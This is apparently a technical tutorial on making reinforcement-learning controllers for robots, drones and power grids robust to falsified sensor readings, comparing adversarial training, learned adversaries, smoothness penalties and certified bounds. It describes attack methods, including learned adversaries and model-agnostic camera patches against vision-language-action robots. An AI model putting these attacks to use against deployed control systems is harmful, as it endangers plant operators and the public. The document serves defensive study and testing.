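Reward measures how well a controller does its job, but it can understate the failures that matter most. Suppose a heating controller earns one point for every hour the room stays within 1 °C of its setpoint. In a 1,000-hour test, one attack pushes the boiler over its pressure limit for three hours and lowers the reward by three points. Another leaves the room 1.5 °C too cold for 300 hours and lowers the reward by 300 points. Measured by reward, the second attack is a hundred times worse, although it endangers nobody. Reward and safety also differ for the simulated robots, since a robot that stops walking loses most of its reward but may be safe.

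The defender should therefore keep a second total,

C = Σ c(t)

where c(t) is 1 if the plant breaks a safety limit at step t and 0 otherwise. The largest excursion beyond the limit and the time until the first one are also worth recording, because a brief overshoot and a burst tank would each count as a single violation. Safe reinforcement learning builds this into training: the controller maximises its reward while keeping the expected value of C below a set level. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, from 2026, targets such controllers without using their gradients. A constraint that a controller meets on true readings gives no assurance about false ones, because the controller may be steering away from a danger that its readings place somewhere else.

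The test also needs its own attack. An adversary that learns to reduce reward may never discover how to break a limit, particularly if the violation lowers the reward by only three points in a thousand. The tester therefore replaces the adversary's reward of −r with c(t) and trains it again. The same software works, because c(t) depends only on the state of the plant and the action taken, so the problem is still an ordinary Markov decision process. The defender needs both results because the two adversaries may find different weaknesses.

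Some simulators cannot register a limit violation. In CityLearn, the grid never runs out of power, so every score omits the most serious consequence of a coordinated attack. Broda-Milian notes that when a grid is already heavily loaded, even a 5% rise in demand across a large share of users could cause cascading outages. Before testing, the defender should check that the simulator includes the limits the real plant must not cross and the consequences of crossing them.

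Estimating the rate of rare violations also takes far more test runs than estimating an average reward. The 50 episodes behind each PPO result are enough to estimate the average reward. If none of the 50 contains a violation, the defender can conclude with 95% confidence only that the violation rate is below about 6% per episode. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 episodes without a violation, and the result holds only for the attack the defender ran.

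## Training the controller on attacked inputs

The most direct defence is to attack the controller while it is still learning, so that it gets practice at acting on false readings. This method, adversarial training, aims at a min-max problem: find the policy weights θ that earn the highest return against the adversary ν that harms them most,

max over θ [ min over ν J(θ, ν) ]

where J(θ, ν) is the expected return when ν picks each false reading from the permitted box B(s). Suppose one policy earns 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst attack, while another earns 80 and 60. Ordinary training would select the first policy, and the min-max goal selects the second.

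Finding the worst adversary after every change of weights would take far too long, so training programs approximate it. One round of the simplest version runs as follows:

1. With the plant in state s, the program decides at random whether to attack this step. If so, it takes a few gradient steps to find a damaging reading ŝ within B(s). Otherwise ŝ = s.
2. The controller chooses an action based on ŝ.
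3. The plant moves on from its true state s and returns a reward.
4. After a batch of steps, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions with high returns become more likely.
5. The next batch begins, with new attacks computed against the new weights.

Mądry and colleagues made image classifiers much more robust with a loop of this kind. In control, the same recipe can destroy the controller.

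### How the simplest version fails

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues trained PPO controllers this way, attacking either half or all of the training steps. The table gives each controller's average reward without an attack and its reward under the strongest of five attacks.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3,168 / 734 | 4,619 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| Half of steps attacked | 174 / 42 | −11 / −12 | 234 / 98 |
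| All steps attacked | 6 / 4 | −113 / −115 | 141 / 113 |

The adversarially trained controllers earned less *without* an attack than the ordinary ones earned under the strongest attack.

Training on attacked inputs also hurt algorithms other than PPO. With DDPG, which, unlike PPO, trains a critic Q(s, a), attacking every training step cut Hopper's natural reward from 3,302 to 973 and its reward under attack from 606 to 24. For the version with half the steps attacked, the natural rewards in the published table are identical to those of the ordinary controllers on all five tasks, which looks like a copying error. In the video game Pong, a controller trained with half its frames attacked scored 10 instead of the perfect 21 when not under attack, and still scored −21, the lowest possible score, when attacked.

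Critic-based adversarial training doesn't always make normal performance collapse. When Zhang and colleagues tested it again in 2021, the Hopper controller kept a natural reward of 2,755 and the HalfCheetah controller 5,241, so the details of the implementation evidently matter a great deal. But the strongest attack still reduced Hopper's reward to 291, less than half of what the undefended controller kept. Both papers found that the method doesn't reliably protect the controller.

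Weak attacks during training are one likely cause. The 2020 training attack searched for the reading with the lowest state value V(ŝ), and the same attack had barely affected the undefended Walker2d controller. Training on errors that do little harm does little to prepare a controller for harmful ones. Early in training, the critic is also close to random, so its gradient doesn't help the attack find harmful readings.

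The natural reward also collapsed, which weak attacks cannot explain but a lost learning signal might. If each attacked step has a 5% chance of making a half-trained robot fall, a robot attacked at every step has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of staying up for 100 steps. With half the steps attacked, the chance is about 8%, and with one step in twenty it is 77%. When nearly every run ends in an early fall with the same tiny reward, the algorithm has almost no information for telling good actions from bad ones. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a narrow bridge. If the attacker hides everything while the agent is on the bridge, the agent cannot learn to cross, however long it trains.

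Errors also compound through the feedback loop. Under constant attack, the controller trains mostly in the states the attacks push it into and rarely reaches the steady gait that earns most of the reward. It is unclear how much each cause contributed to the Hopper result.

### Training the adversary alongside the controller

The 2021 paper's answer was alternating training with learned adversaries, or ATLA. It replaces the gradient attack with a learned adversary of the kind already used to test the undefended controllers. Each round has two halves:

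1. The program freezes the adversary's weights φ and runs the controller against it for a batch of steps. PPO then updates the controller's weights θ to raise the return.
2. The program freezes θ, runs the same contest for another batch, and updates φ to lower the return.

Every training step is attacked, yet the controllers kept most of their natural reward, plausibly because the adversary starts out untrained. Its first attacks are little more harmful than noise, and they grow more damaging only as the controller improves. In the first half, the learning algorithm has to use the false readings ŝ that the controller received, because Zhang and colleagues found that substituting the true states s led to worse controllers.

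To the controller, a fixed adversary behaves like a faulty sensor that shows ŝ with probability ν(ŝ | s) when the true state is s. Two different states can produce the same reading, so the latest reading no longer contains everything the controller needs. Zhang and colleagues prove that the controller's problem is then a partially observable Markov decision process, in which the best policy generally has to use the history of readings and actions.

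A controller that remembers past readings can estimate the true state more precisely. For example, if a position reading can be wrong by up to 0.1 and the first reading is 0.50, the cart is between 0.40 and 0.60. The controller then moves the cart by exactly 0.15, which puts it between 0.55 and 0.75. If the next reading is 0.56, that reading alone places the cart between 0.46 and 0.66. Combining the two ranges places it between 0.55 and 0.66, so remembering the first reading reduces the width of the range from 0.20 to 0.11. An attacker can prevent this reduction by making the false readings consistent with the cart's motion. If the readings are 0.50 and 0.65, the two ranges are identical, and combining them does not reduce the uncertainty.

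In the grid world where the adversary had driven an agent into traps, an exact solver found a history-based policy with eight internal states that almost eliminated the adversary's effect. Such solvers cannot handle problems as large as controlling a walking robot. ATLA instead gives the controller a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which learns what to store in a set of numbers it carries from one step to the next. Memory helps only in combination with adversarial training, as the results for the undefended LSTM controllers showed.

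### What ATLA achieved, and how the figures have aged

Zhang and colleagues tested the defended controllers in the same way as the undefended ones. For each setting, they trained 21 controllers, ranked them by their lowest reward under four of the six types of attack, and tested the median controller against all six. They used the median because reinforcement learning results vary greatly between runs. The learned adversaries in the test were new networks, so a controller could not do well just by adapting to the adversary used in training, but they had the same budget as that adversary.

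The table again gives the natural reward followed by the reward under the strongest attack found. It includes the smoothness penalty both alone and combined with ATLA. This penalty is a term in the training objective that discourages the action from changing when the reading changes slightly.

| | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,167 / 636 | 4,472 / 1,086 | 5,687 / −872 | 7,117 / −660 |
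| Critic-based adversarial training | 2,755 / 291 | 4,058 / 733 | 3,469 / −672 | 5,241 / 447 |
| Smoothness penalty only | 3,705 / 1,076 | 4,487 / 2,908 | 4,292 / 2,511 | 3,632 / 3,028 |
| ATLA, no memory | 2,559 / 976 | 3,138 / 2,213 | 4,894 / 33 | 5,417 / 2,170 |
| ATLA with LSTM | 3,487 / 1,224 | 3,920 / 3,219 | 5,612 / 716 | 5,766 / 2,485 |
| ATLA with LSTM and smoothness | 3,291 / 1,772 | 3,842 / 3,239 | 5,359 / 3,765 | 6,157 / 4,806 |

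Combining ATLA with memory and the smoothness penalty gave the highest reward under attack on all four robots. On Ant, which has 111 inputs, ATLA with memory kept only 13% of its natural reward under attack, and adding the penalty raised that to 70%. On Walker2d, which has 17 inputs, the penalty did not improve on ATLA. This fits the idea that a controller has two separate weaknesses: a network whose output changes too much when its inputs change slightly, and a policy unsuited to false readings. The first weakness would be worse with more inputs, because the network adds up more small changes.

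The effect on natural reward also varied between robots. HalfCheetah's fell by 13%, while Hopper's rose slightly, though Hopper kept only about half of that reward under attack. ATLA controllers trained for 5 million steps on three of the robots, compared with 2 million for ordinary PPO. Zhang and colleagues report that longer training did not help ordinary controllers under strong attacks, so the extra steps probably don't explain the gap between the two methods.

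These results are from 2021, and stronger attacks have since lowered comparable figures. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) reports an ATLA controller for Walker2d with a natural reward of 3,948, close to the 2021 value, but a worst reward of 2,359, compared with 3,219 in the 2021 paper. Most of the difference came from training the adversary with soft actor-critic (SAC) instead of PPO. The PPO adversary lowered the reward only to 3,416. Another defended controller, Robust-PPO, seemed almost immune to the PPO adversary, with a reward of 4,101, but the SAC adversary lowered its reward to 293.

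On Ant, Robust-PPO scored 5,543 without an attack and 3,196 under the worst one. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) reports 5,367 without an attack for an Ant controller trained with the smoothness penalty. That controller's score fell to 4,227 under a learned adversary of the 2021 kind and to 2,355 under PA-AD, a newer attack in which a network learns which way to push the action and a gradient search finds a sensor reading that pushes it that way. The best recent worst-case scores for Ant are no higher than the 3,765 from 2021, but they come from a harder test, so the 2021 score is better read as an upper limit on what that controller would score under today's attacks.

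ATLA itself is still in use. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) included it among 17 methods in a common software library and tested them under 273 settings that disturbed observations, actions, dynamics and more. Robust methods beat ordinary ones on average, but both deteriorated markedly as the disturbances grew. The type of disturbance a method was designed for did not reliably predict which types it handled well. A defender therefore has to test the trained controller against the attack in the threat model, even when the method was designed for that attack.

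### Attack, retrain and attack again on a walking robot

The best evidence that adversarial training works outside a simulator comes from a study of ANYmal, a four-legged robot. In *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked a controller that had rarely failed in the field and had already proved itself in the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a competition in underground environments.

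The adversary's limits came from field experience. It could alter the estimate of the robot's orientation by up to 3°, because the real estimator's errors reached almost 3° on flat indoor floors. It could also command velocities of up to 0.5 m/s and turning rates of up to 0.5 radians per second, and push each foot with up to 15 newtons. It could not alter the joint sensor readings, whose real errors are negligible. No value could change by more than a tenth of its maximum in one 0.02-second step, and a penalty on the adversary's network kept its output smooth. Without that penalty, the output jumped between the extremes, which real estimation errors don't do.

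The adversary lost reward for every step the robot stayed up and gained more for tilting it, shaking it and overloading its motors. When Shi and colleagues instead gave the adversary the controller's reward with the sign reversed, it made the robot walk badly but never fall. Within these limits, false orientation, commands and pushes could not topple the robot individually, but any two of them together could.

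The hardware test covered only attacks on the orientation and the commands, because the pushes could not be reproduced exactly. The results matched those in simulation. The robot stayed on its feet with orientation errors of up to 2°, but started to fall when they reached up to 3°, and an early stop then protected it.

Shi and colleagues then resumed training from the existing weights, with a 5% chance that the learned adversary would replace the usual random disturbances. A new adversary, trained from scratch against the improved controller, could not make the robot fall. It still failed when they widened the orientation error to 5°, both in simulation and on the real robot, even with an operator adding disturbances by hand. Retraining barely changed how accurately the robot followed speed commands, with the average error changing by at most 0.008 m/s across four types of terrain.

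Unlike Hopper's controller, ANYmal's could already walk when the attacks began. It faced them in one case in twenty, compared with one step in two for Hopper. ANYmal's adversary was also limited to errors that a good controller could survive.

A simpler experiment in the same study shows that retraining can leave a controller vulnerable to attacks it wasn't trained on. Shi and colleagues trained a basic walking controller and let an adversary push the robot's body with up to 100 newtons forwards, backwards or to one side, but not the other. The adversary made the robot fall every time, although the robot had not fallen once in four standard push tests that used forces in the same range and totalled 1,000 trials. The researchers then retrained the controller against the adversary's pushes and trained a new adversary that could push to either side. The new adversary also made the robot fall,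 mainly by pushing to the side left out of training.

Those were real pushes, not false readings, but a sensor test can leave the same gap. A building controller trained only on thermometers that read too high has not learned to handle ones that read too low. Likewise, the failure of the second attack on the competition controller is evidence only about the channels and ranges that the adversary could search. Each adversary also tends to settle on one way of causing a failure, so Shi and colleagues trained others with different rewards and found overloaded knee motors and collisions between the robot's own parts.

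Training with random disturbances, a common technique called domain randomisation, helped less. A robot trained with random pushes of up to 100 newtons withstood larger attacks than one trained without them, but a learned adversary with the same force limit still toppled it.

### Voltage control on a power grid

Adversarial training with plain gradient attacks can work when the task tolerates errors. *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control* (Chung and Zhang, 2026) trains controllers for a simulated grid with 123 connection points. Once an hour, the controller sets inverters, capacitors, voltage regulators and batteries to keep every voltage within 5% of nominal. The attacker can alter each voltage reading by up to 0.1. If that figure is in the same units as the voltages, it is 10% of nominal, or twice the permitted deviation.

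Training began without attacks. From episode 1,000 of 9,000, the program had a 0.5 probability of replacing the next observation with one attacked by 20 steps of projected gradient descent. Chung and Zhang delayed the attacks because strong ones made training unstable when introduced too early. They also trained a controller against FGSM, a one-step attack, and tested both controllers against both attacks over 50 simulated days.

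| Training | Natural reward | Reward under FGSM | Reward under PGD | Voltage violations under FGSM / PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | −7.11 | −23.34 | −19.96 | 3,000 / 5,437 |
| FGSM | −6.88 | −9.43 | −10.35 | 0 / 257 |
| PGD | −6.73 | −9.16 | −8.49 | 0 / 0 |

Both defended controllers did slightly better than the ordinary one even without an attack, but the ordinary controller is a poor benchmark because it caused 650 violations on true readings. FGSM reduced the ordinary controller's reward more than PGD did, but PGD caused almost twice as many violations. A defender who looked only at reward would therefore have picked FGSM, the less dangerous attack, as the worst case.

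Attacking half the steps worked here but ruined Hopper. The delay probably helped, and the task most likely did too. A day on the grid has 24 steps and continues after a mistake, so the learning algorithm always receives a full day's rewards, whereas Hopper's episode ends when it falls. The protection against an unfamiliar attack is weaker than the table suggests, because PGD and FGSM follow the same gradient within the same budget, and neither plans ahead as a learned adversary does.

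### Attacks that leave the task solvable

Schott and colleagues address the lost learning signal directly, by adjusting the strength of the attack to the situation. They allow an attack only if a policy adapted to it could still reach

worst value + α · (natural value − worst value)

where α lies between 0 and 1. If a state is worth 1,000 without an attack and 200 under the worst one, α = 0.6 requires that a return of at least 680 remain within reach. On the narrow bridge this permits only a faint attack, while in open ground it permits a strong one.

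The best policy under each attack is unknown, so the method uses a slightly older copy of the controller as a stand-in. A critic learns to predict that copy's return for each state and attack size. At each step, the program checks 40 sizes, finds the largest one that meets the requirement, and draws the attack size at random around it. It also includes an occasional very strong attack.

Schott and colleagues fine-tuned an already trained HalfCheetah controller for 30 million steps. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. Controllers trained at one fixed attack size were robust near that size but noticeably worse at smaller or larger ones. Drawing the size uniformly at random gave broader protection, but the adaptive method beat it at every size tested and kept a higher natural reward. The main comparison used the same gradient attack in training and testing and varied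 only its strength. It covered a single simulated robot, with three training runs per setting. The comparison supports varying the attack strength but gives little evidence of how the controllers would fare against a learned adversary.

### Teaching a drone to recognise false readings

In a simulator, the exact details of each attack (which sensor, how large an error, for how long) are available during training. ARMOR, a drone controller by Dash, Chan and colleagues (2025), uses them to train a "teacher" network, which condenses these details and the drone's sensor readings into a vector of 20 numbers. PPO trains the controller on this vector. A "student" LSTM then learns to produce the same vector from the last 200 steps of sensor data alone, and it replaces the teacher in flight.

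Dash and colleagues compared ARMOR with robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL), in which controller and adversary train against each other. When both had trained on the attacks used in the test, the difference was small. Averaged over attacks on five sensors, ARMOR completed 88% of missions and RARL 83%, and neither crashed. The gap widened with attacks on a sensor that neither had seen attacked before:

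| Trained on → tested on | RARL: success / crashes | ARMOR: success / crashes |
|---|---|---|
| GPS → gyroscope | 0% / 60% | 60% / 0% |
| GPS → gyroscope and accelerometer | 0% / 75% | 50% / 10% |
| Gyroscope → GPS | 5% / 70% | 70% / 5% |
| Gyroscope → GPS and accelerometer | 5% / 80% | 55% / 8% |

In RARL's results, as with ANYmal's one-sided pushes, training against one kind of error gave almost no protection from another. ARMOR needed about half as many training steps, under 600,000 compared with nearly 1.2 million. But the attacks were drifting, oscillating or random sensor errors, and none was computed from the controller's gradient. The student is a neural network, so an attacker who knew its weights could compute sensor readings that make it produce a misleading vector. Until someone tests this, ARMOR's figures apply only to spoofed and jammed sensors in a simulator, not to white-box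 attacks like those on Hopper or Ant.

### Robot models that read images

Running thousands of attacked episodes is expensive when the controller is a large vision-language-action model. Xu, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrain only the visual encoder, the part that turns a camera image into a list of features. They first compute a patch that an attacker could place within the camera's view. It pushes the features of the altered image away from those of the clean one and disrupts their match with the written instruction. Fine-tuning then adjusts the encoder so that the clean and the altered image produce similar features, roughly by keeping the distance

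‖E(x) − E(x̂)‖

small, where E is the encoder, x the clean image and x̂ the altered one.

This objective needs only pairs of images, so the robot doesn't have to act during training, which avoids both the lost learning signal and the compounding errors. But for the same reason, training treats all changes in the features alike, whether they would make the arm drop a cup or have no effect on its behavior. The patch does not depend on a particular model's architecture, so an attacker can build one without knowing which model a robot runs. A defender who adopts the method should test it with patches from a different attack and measure completed tasks as well as feature distances.

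### Choosing the settings

The share of training episodes that contain attacks determines how much reward without attacks the controller will give up for more reward under attack. Suppose a change to the controller lowers reward by 100 points without an attack and raises it by 1,000 under one. If a fraction p of episodes contains attacks, training favours the change when 1,000p exceeds 100(1 − p), or when p is above about 9%. The successful studies used shares from 5% on ANYmal to 100% in ATLA, so no single share is right. A small share is a safer starting point for a plant where one mistake ends the episode.

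The attack budget ε should normally start at zero and grow. For a run of 10 million steps with a final budget of 0.15, a reasonable but untested first attempt would be 2 million steps without attacks, then 6 million steps with the budget rising by 0.025 per million, then 2 million steps at the full budget. In the last phase, it makes sense to draw the attack size at random up to the limit, because the controllers trained at a fixed size specialised so narrowly.

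Gradient attacks add computation to training, and learned adversaries require more simulated experience. Running 20 steps of PGD at each of 10 million training steps adds 200 million forward and backward passes through the network. That is manageable for a network with two layers of 64 neurons but may be impractical for a vision-language-action model. ATLA spends half of its simulated steps on the adversary. Repeated runs add far more. Training 21 controllers for 5 million steps each takes 105 million steps, not counting those needed to train the 100 to 200 adversaries for the final test. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, prefer penalties on the network because these need no extra attacked runs. They also note that adding the smoothness penalty to attack-based training has consistently improved robustness,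 as it did for ATLA.

### Recognising a failed run

The clearest warning is a natural reward that drops when the attacks begin and does not recover. The defender can then go back to the last good weights and resume with a smaller attack budget or a smaller share of attacked inputs. Watching the controller's actions also helps, because a controller that has stopped acting, like the one that never used its battery, may earn a steady reward under every attack.

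A rising reward against the training adversary is weak evidence of robustness, since the controller may have adapted only to that adversary's attacks. The defender should periodically freeze the controller and train a new adversary against it, preferably with a different algorithm. If the reward stays high against the old adversary but drops sharply against the new one, the training has covered too few attacks.

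A controller can also come to depend on being attacked. Over 50 episodes, the memoryless ATLA controller for Hopper averaged 2,559 on true readings and 3,497 under the critic-based attack, a gap too large to attribute to chance. It may have learned to correct for distortions even when there are none. This is a serious fault because most plants will run without attacks on their sensors nearly all the time. The obvious remedy is to include more episodes without attacks in training.

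The weights at the end of training may not be the best. The Hopper controller trained with ATLA, memory and the smoothness penalty scored 3,181 under the Robust Sarsa attack after 80% of its training, but 2,244 at the end. Saving the weights regularly and testing each set takes little extra work, but the final test needs adversaries that weren't used to choose the weights.

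## Limiting how far the action can move

Adversarial training prepares a controller for the attacks it meets during training. All these attacks exploit how far the action moves when a reading changes by up to ε, so a defender can also limit that movement. Training can penalise it. For some networks, a computer can also produce a certificate, which is a proof that the movement stays within a set limit for every reading in the permitted box, including those that no attack has tried.

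### Penalising the largest change

In 2020, Zhang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to PPO and named the result state-adversarial PPO, or SA-PPO. For each state s in a batch of training runs, SA-PPO looks for the reading ŝ in the box B(s) that most shifts the action's bell curve, with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, and then adds up the results:

R(θ) = ½ Σₛ max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

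Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus a penalty, κ · R(θ), where κ sets the penalty's weight. If a motor's action has a standard deviation of 0.1 and the worst reading shifts its mean by 0.05, that state adds ½ × (0.05/0.1)² = 0.125 to R(θ). This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and shifted bell curves, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The maximal action difference attack maximises the same quantity, so the penalty directly counters it. The robot acts on true readings throughout training, which avoids the early falls that probably spoiled adversarial training on Hopper.

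Because the gradient is zero at the true reading, Zhang and colleagues tried two other ways of estimating the maximum change. Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) adds random noise to each gradient step so that the search can leave its starting point. After ten steps it usually finds a bad reading, but perhaps not the worst, so it can underestimate the maximum change. Convex relaxation instead computes an upper limit that the true maximum cannot exceed, and training lowers that limit. An efficient version takes about three times as long as an ordinary pass through the network. With both methods, the budget rises from zero to its full value over the first three quarters of training.

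### How much reward the bound protects

The theoretical case for the penalty is the bound on lost value in the state-adversarial decision process. Let D be the largest total variation distance between the controller's action distributions on a true reading and on a permitted false one. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event, so it lies between 0 and 1. If r_max is the largest single-step reward in absolute value, then

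loss of value ≤ 2 · [1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] · r_max · D

At γ = 0.99, the bound is informative only when D is below about 0.01. For two bell curves of equal width, that means a shift of at most 0.025 standard deviations. For the motor in the example, the mean action could shift by only 0.0025.

Trained controllers are far from this. For the SA-PPO controllers trained with convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues computed upper limits on the KL divergence of 0.123 on Hopper, 0.098 on Walker2d and 3.53 on Humanoid. The limits for ordinary PPO were about 32, 32 and 925,000. Hopper's 0.123 corresponds to a D of about 0.20, so the bound allows a loss of about 3,900 · r_max, which is 19 times the largest possible loss. The true change in the tested states may be smaller than these limits, but D also has to cover states the tests never reached.

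Tighter algebra doesn't solve the problem. If the false readings change the chosen action with a probability of at most D at each step, and a single changed action could ruin the rest of the run, the loss is at most

2 · D · r_max / [(1 − γ)(1 − γ(1 − D))]

This bound never exceeds 200 · r_max, the largest possible loss, but at D = 0.20 it is still about 192 · r_max. Neither bound uses information about the plant, so both must hold even for a plant where a single wrong action is fatal.

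The training objective also differs from the theorem because it sums changes over the states visited in training, while D is a maximum over all states. The case for the penalty therefore rests on experiments and on the plausible idea that an attacker who can barely move the action can usually do little harm.

### What the penalty achieved

The experimental results are much better than the theory suggests. The table gives average rewards from the 2020 study, without an attack and under the strongest of five attacks.

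| | Hopper | Walker2d | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3,168 / 734 | 4,619 / 914 | 5,271 / 884 |
| SA-PPO with SGLD | 3,523 / 1,403 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 6,624 / 6,074 |
| SA-PPO with convex relaxation | 3,704 / 1,224 | 4,487 / 2,076 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

On Humanoid, the SGLD version kept 92% of its natural reward under attack, and its natural reward was a quarter higher than ordinary PPO's. But Humanoid had the weakest certificate of the three robots. Its KL limit of 3.53 allows a D of about 0.82, so the result can't be explained by the theorem.

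None of the five attacks plans ahead as a learned adversary does. In 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, such an adversary lowered SA-PPO's reward further than the older attacks did on all four robots. On Walker2d, for example, the reward was 2,908 under the learned adversary and 3,668 under the older attacks. The tests did not include Humanoid, so SA-PPO's reward of 6,074 on that robot might also fall against a learned adversary.

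The penalty can also reduce performance when there is no attack. Without an attack, the SA-PPO controller for HalfCheetah got only about half the reward of ordinary PPO. Its scores were very steady, between 3,589 and 3,624 under the four weakest attacks, but an operator may not want a controller that runs at half speed. On Hopper, the largest penalty tested, κ = 1.0, cut the reward without an attack to 1,436. No value of κ gave as much reward under attack as the best controllers trained against learned adversaries.

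### Proving a limit on one action

Suppose a tiny controller has two inputs and computes

u = relu(x₁ + x₂) − relu(x₁ − x₂)

where relu(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. At the reading (0.5, 0.2), the action is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. How far can an attacker move it with ε = 0.1?

Interval propagation bounds the action by passing ranges through the network instead of single numbers. The first input lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and the second between 0.1 and 0.3, so their sum lies between 0.5 and 0.9 and their difference between 0.1 and 0.5. Both ranges are positive, so relu leaves them unchanged. Subtracting the second of these ranges from the first gives a lowest action of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.0 and a highest of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

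The true range is only 0.2 to 0.6. To reach 0.8, x₁ would have to be 0.6 in the sum and 0.4 in the difference at the same time. Interval propagation does not account for the input that both terms share, and this error builds up from layer to layer. The method takes little compute, but Zhang and colleagues warn that its bounds are loose enough to make training unstable, and they combine it with a tighter method.

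Linear relaxation is tighter because it expresses each quantity in terms of the original inputs. In the example, both relu terms are active throughout the box, so u = (x₁ + x₂) − (x₁ − x₂) = 2x₂, which gives exactly 0.2 to 0.6. With ε = 0.2, the difference x₁ − x₂ runs from −0.1 to 0.7, and relu has a kink inside that range. The method then encloses relu(z) between two straight lines, z below and 0.875z + 0.0875 above. The results for the larger budget are:

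| Method | Proven range of u at ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −0.4 to 1.1 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.05 to 0.8 |
| True range | 0.0 to 0.8 |

A branch-and-bound program removes the remaining slack by treating x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases, since relu is a straight line in each. Every neuron with a kink inside its range can double the number of cases, so 30 such neurons could produce over a billion. A larger budget increases the number of these neurons. Good programs settle most cases early, but exact proofs are still practical mainly for small networks and small budgets.

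A Lipschitz bound is a single number L such that changing every input by at most ε moves the action by at most L · ε, whatever the starting point. A simple way to find one is to multiply together the largest possible amplification of each layer. In the example, each layer can at most double a change, so L = 4 and the action can move by at most 0.4. This gives the same range as interval propagation, 0.0 to 0.8. The network's true Lipschitz constant is 2, so this bound is twice as large as necessary.

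The defender computes L once and can use it for every reading and budget, while the other methods need a new calculation for each reading. But L depends on the readings where the network's output changes fastest, even if the plant never produces them. A small L doesn't guarantee a good controller, since one that ignores its sensors has an L of zero.

The harm done by a given movement of the action depends on the plant. Zhang and colleagues applied their penalty to DDPG controllers, whose actions lie between −1 and 1. On Hopper, the proven range of each action was only 0.025 wide on average, compared with 1.448 for the ordinary controller, but the strongest attack still cut the penalized controller's reward from 3,128 to 1,202. On a simulated inverted pendulum, the proven range was much wider, at 0.787, yet no attack lowered the penalized controller's perfect score of 1,000. The ordinary controller's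 score fell to 92.

When a controller picks from a short list of actions, the certificate can show that its choice does not change. For one Pong controller, Zhang and colleagues certified every choice in their test runs against brightness changes of up to 1/255 per pixel. This also guaranteed the score in those runs, but not in runs from other starting positions. On RoadRunner, another Atari game, they could certify only 47.5% of the choices. If 20 steps of a run lack a certificate and each could lead to any of three actions, the defender would have to simulate 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, runs to find the worst score. A missing certificate is not evidence that a controller is weak, since another Pong controller kept its perfect score under attack with none of its choices certified.

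### Guaranteeing the total reward

Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved limits on the loss of total reward without limiting individual actions. Their method adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every reading before the network receives it. The attacker has one budget B for the whole episode:

√(sum of the squares of all changes to all readings) ≤ B

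If the controller reaches a target, such as winning a round, with probability p when there is no attack, then under any attack within the budget it reaches the target with a probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With p = 0.95, the guarantee is 74% at B = σ and 36% at B = 2σ.

The noise provides this protection because it already makes each reading uncertain. A false change of total size B shifts the bell curve of the noise by B/σ standard deviations, which limits how much the probability of any outcome can change. The proof is harder for an attacker who watches the noise and adapts to it, but Kumar and colleagues showed that even this attacker does the most damage by using the whole budget on one number in the first reading. They also constructed a task in which the loss equals the bound, so nobody can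 improve the formula without assuming more about the plant or the controller.

To certify an average reward, the defender runs the noisy controller many times, applies the formula to each possible reward threshold and combines the results. Kumar and colleagues used 10,000 episodes per certificate. On Cartpole and a one-round version of Pong, the guaranteed average reward was higher than an undefended controller's reward under attack. The method treats the network as a black box, so it also works on large networks that take images as input.

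The attacker's total budget B grows with the number of inputs and steps. Changing each of n inputs by ε at each of T steps uses a budget of ε√(nT). For Hopper, with 11 inputs, 1,000 steps and ε = 0.075, that is about 7.9. Keeping B/σ at 1 would require noise with a standard deviation of 7.9, about eight times the natural variation of the readings, and no controller could balance a robot on such data. With a more tolerable σ of 0.2, the same guarantee would cover changes of only about 0.002 to each input at each step. Kumar and colleagues likewise found that their certificates did not scale with the length of the game. The method suits short tasks, or tasks where the attacker can falsify only a few readings.

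Other researchers have since improved the guarantees. *CROP* (2021) derives one guarantee from a Lipschitz constant of the total reward and another by smoothing each state separately. Mu, Marcolino and colleagues (2023), in *ReCePS*, certify the average reward directly for several kinds of budget and obtain higher guaranteed rewards than earlier methods. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, train the controller to tolerate the largest possible certified budget. They achieve up to twice the guaranteed return of earlier training methods, but only for controllers that choose from a fixed list of actions. They also observe that guaranteed returns drop quickly to zero as the budget grows, and that the noise reduces the reward considerably even without an attack.

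An average can hide rare disasters. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, therefore certify a risk-averse score,

(1/β) · log E[exp(β · total reward)], with β < 0

which is roughly the average reward minus |β|/2 times its variance. They tested it on Cartpole, a simulated lunar lander and a machine-replacement problem. Training with some risk aversion generally raised the guarantee, even for the plain average, but too much lowered it because the controllers became overly cautious. A defender who uses this method should therefore try several values of β.

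### Keeping the plant in a safe region

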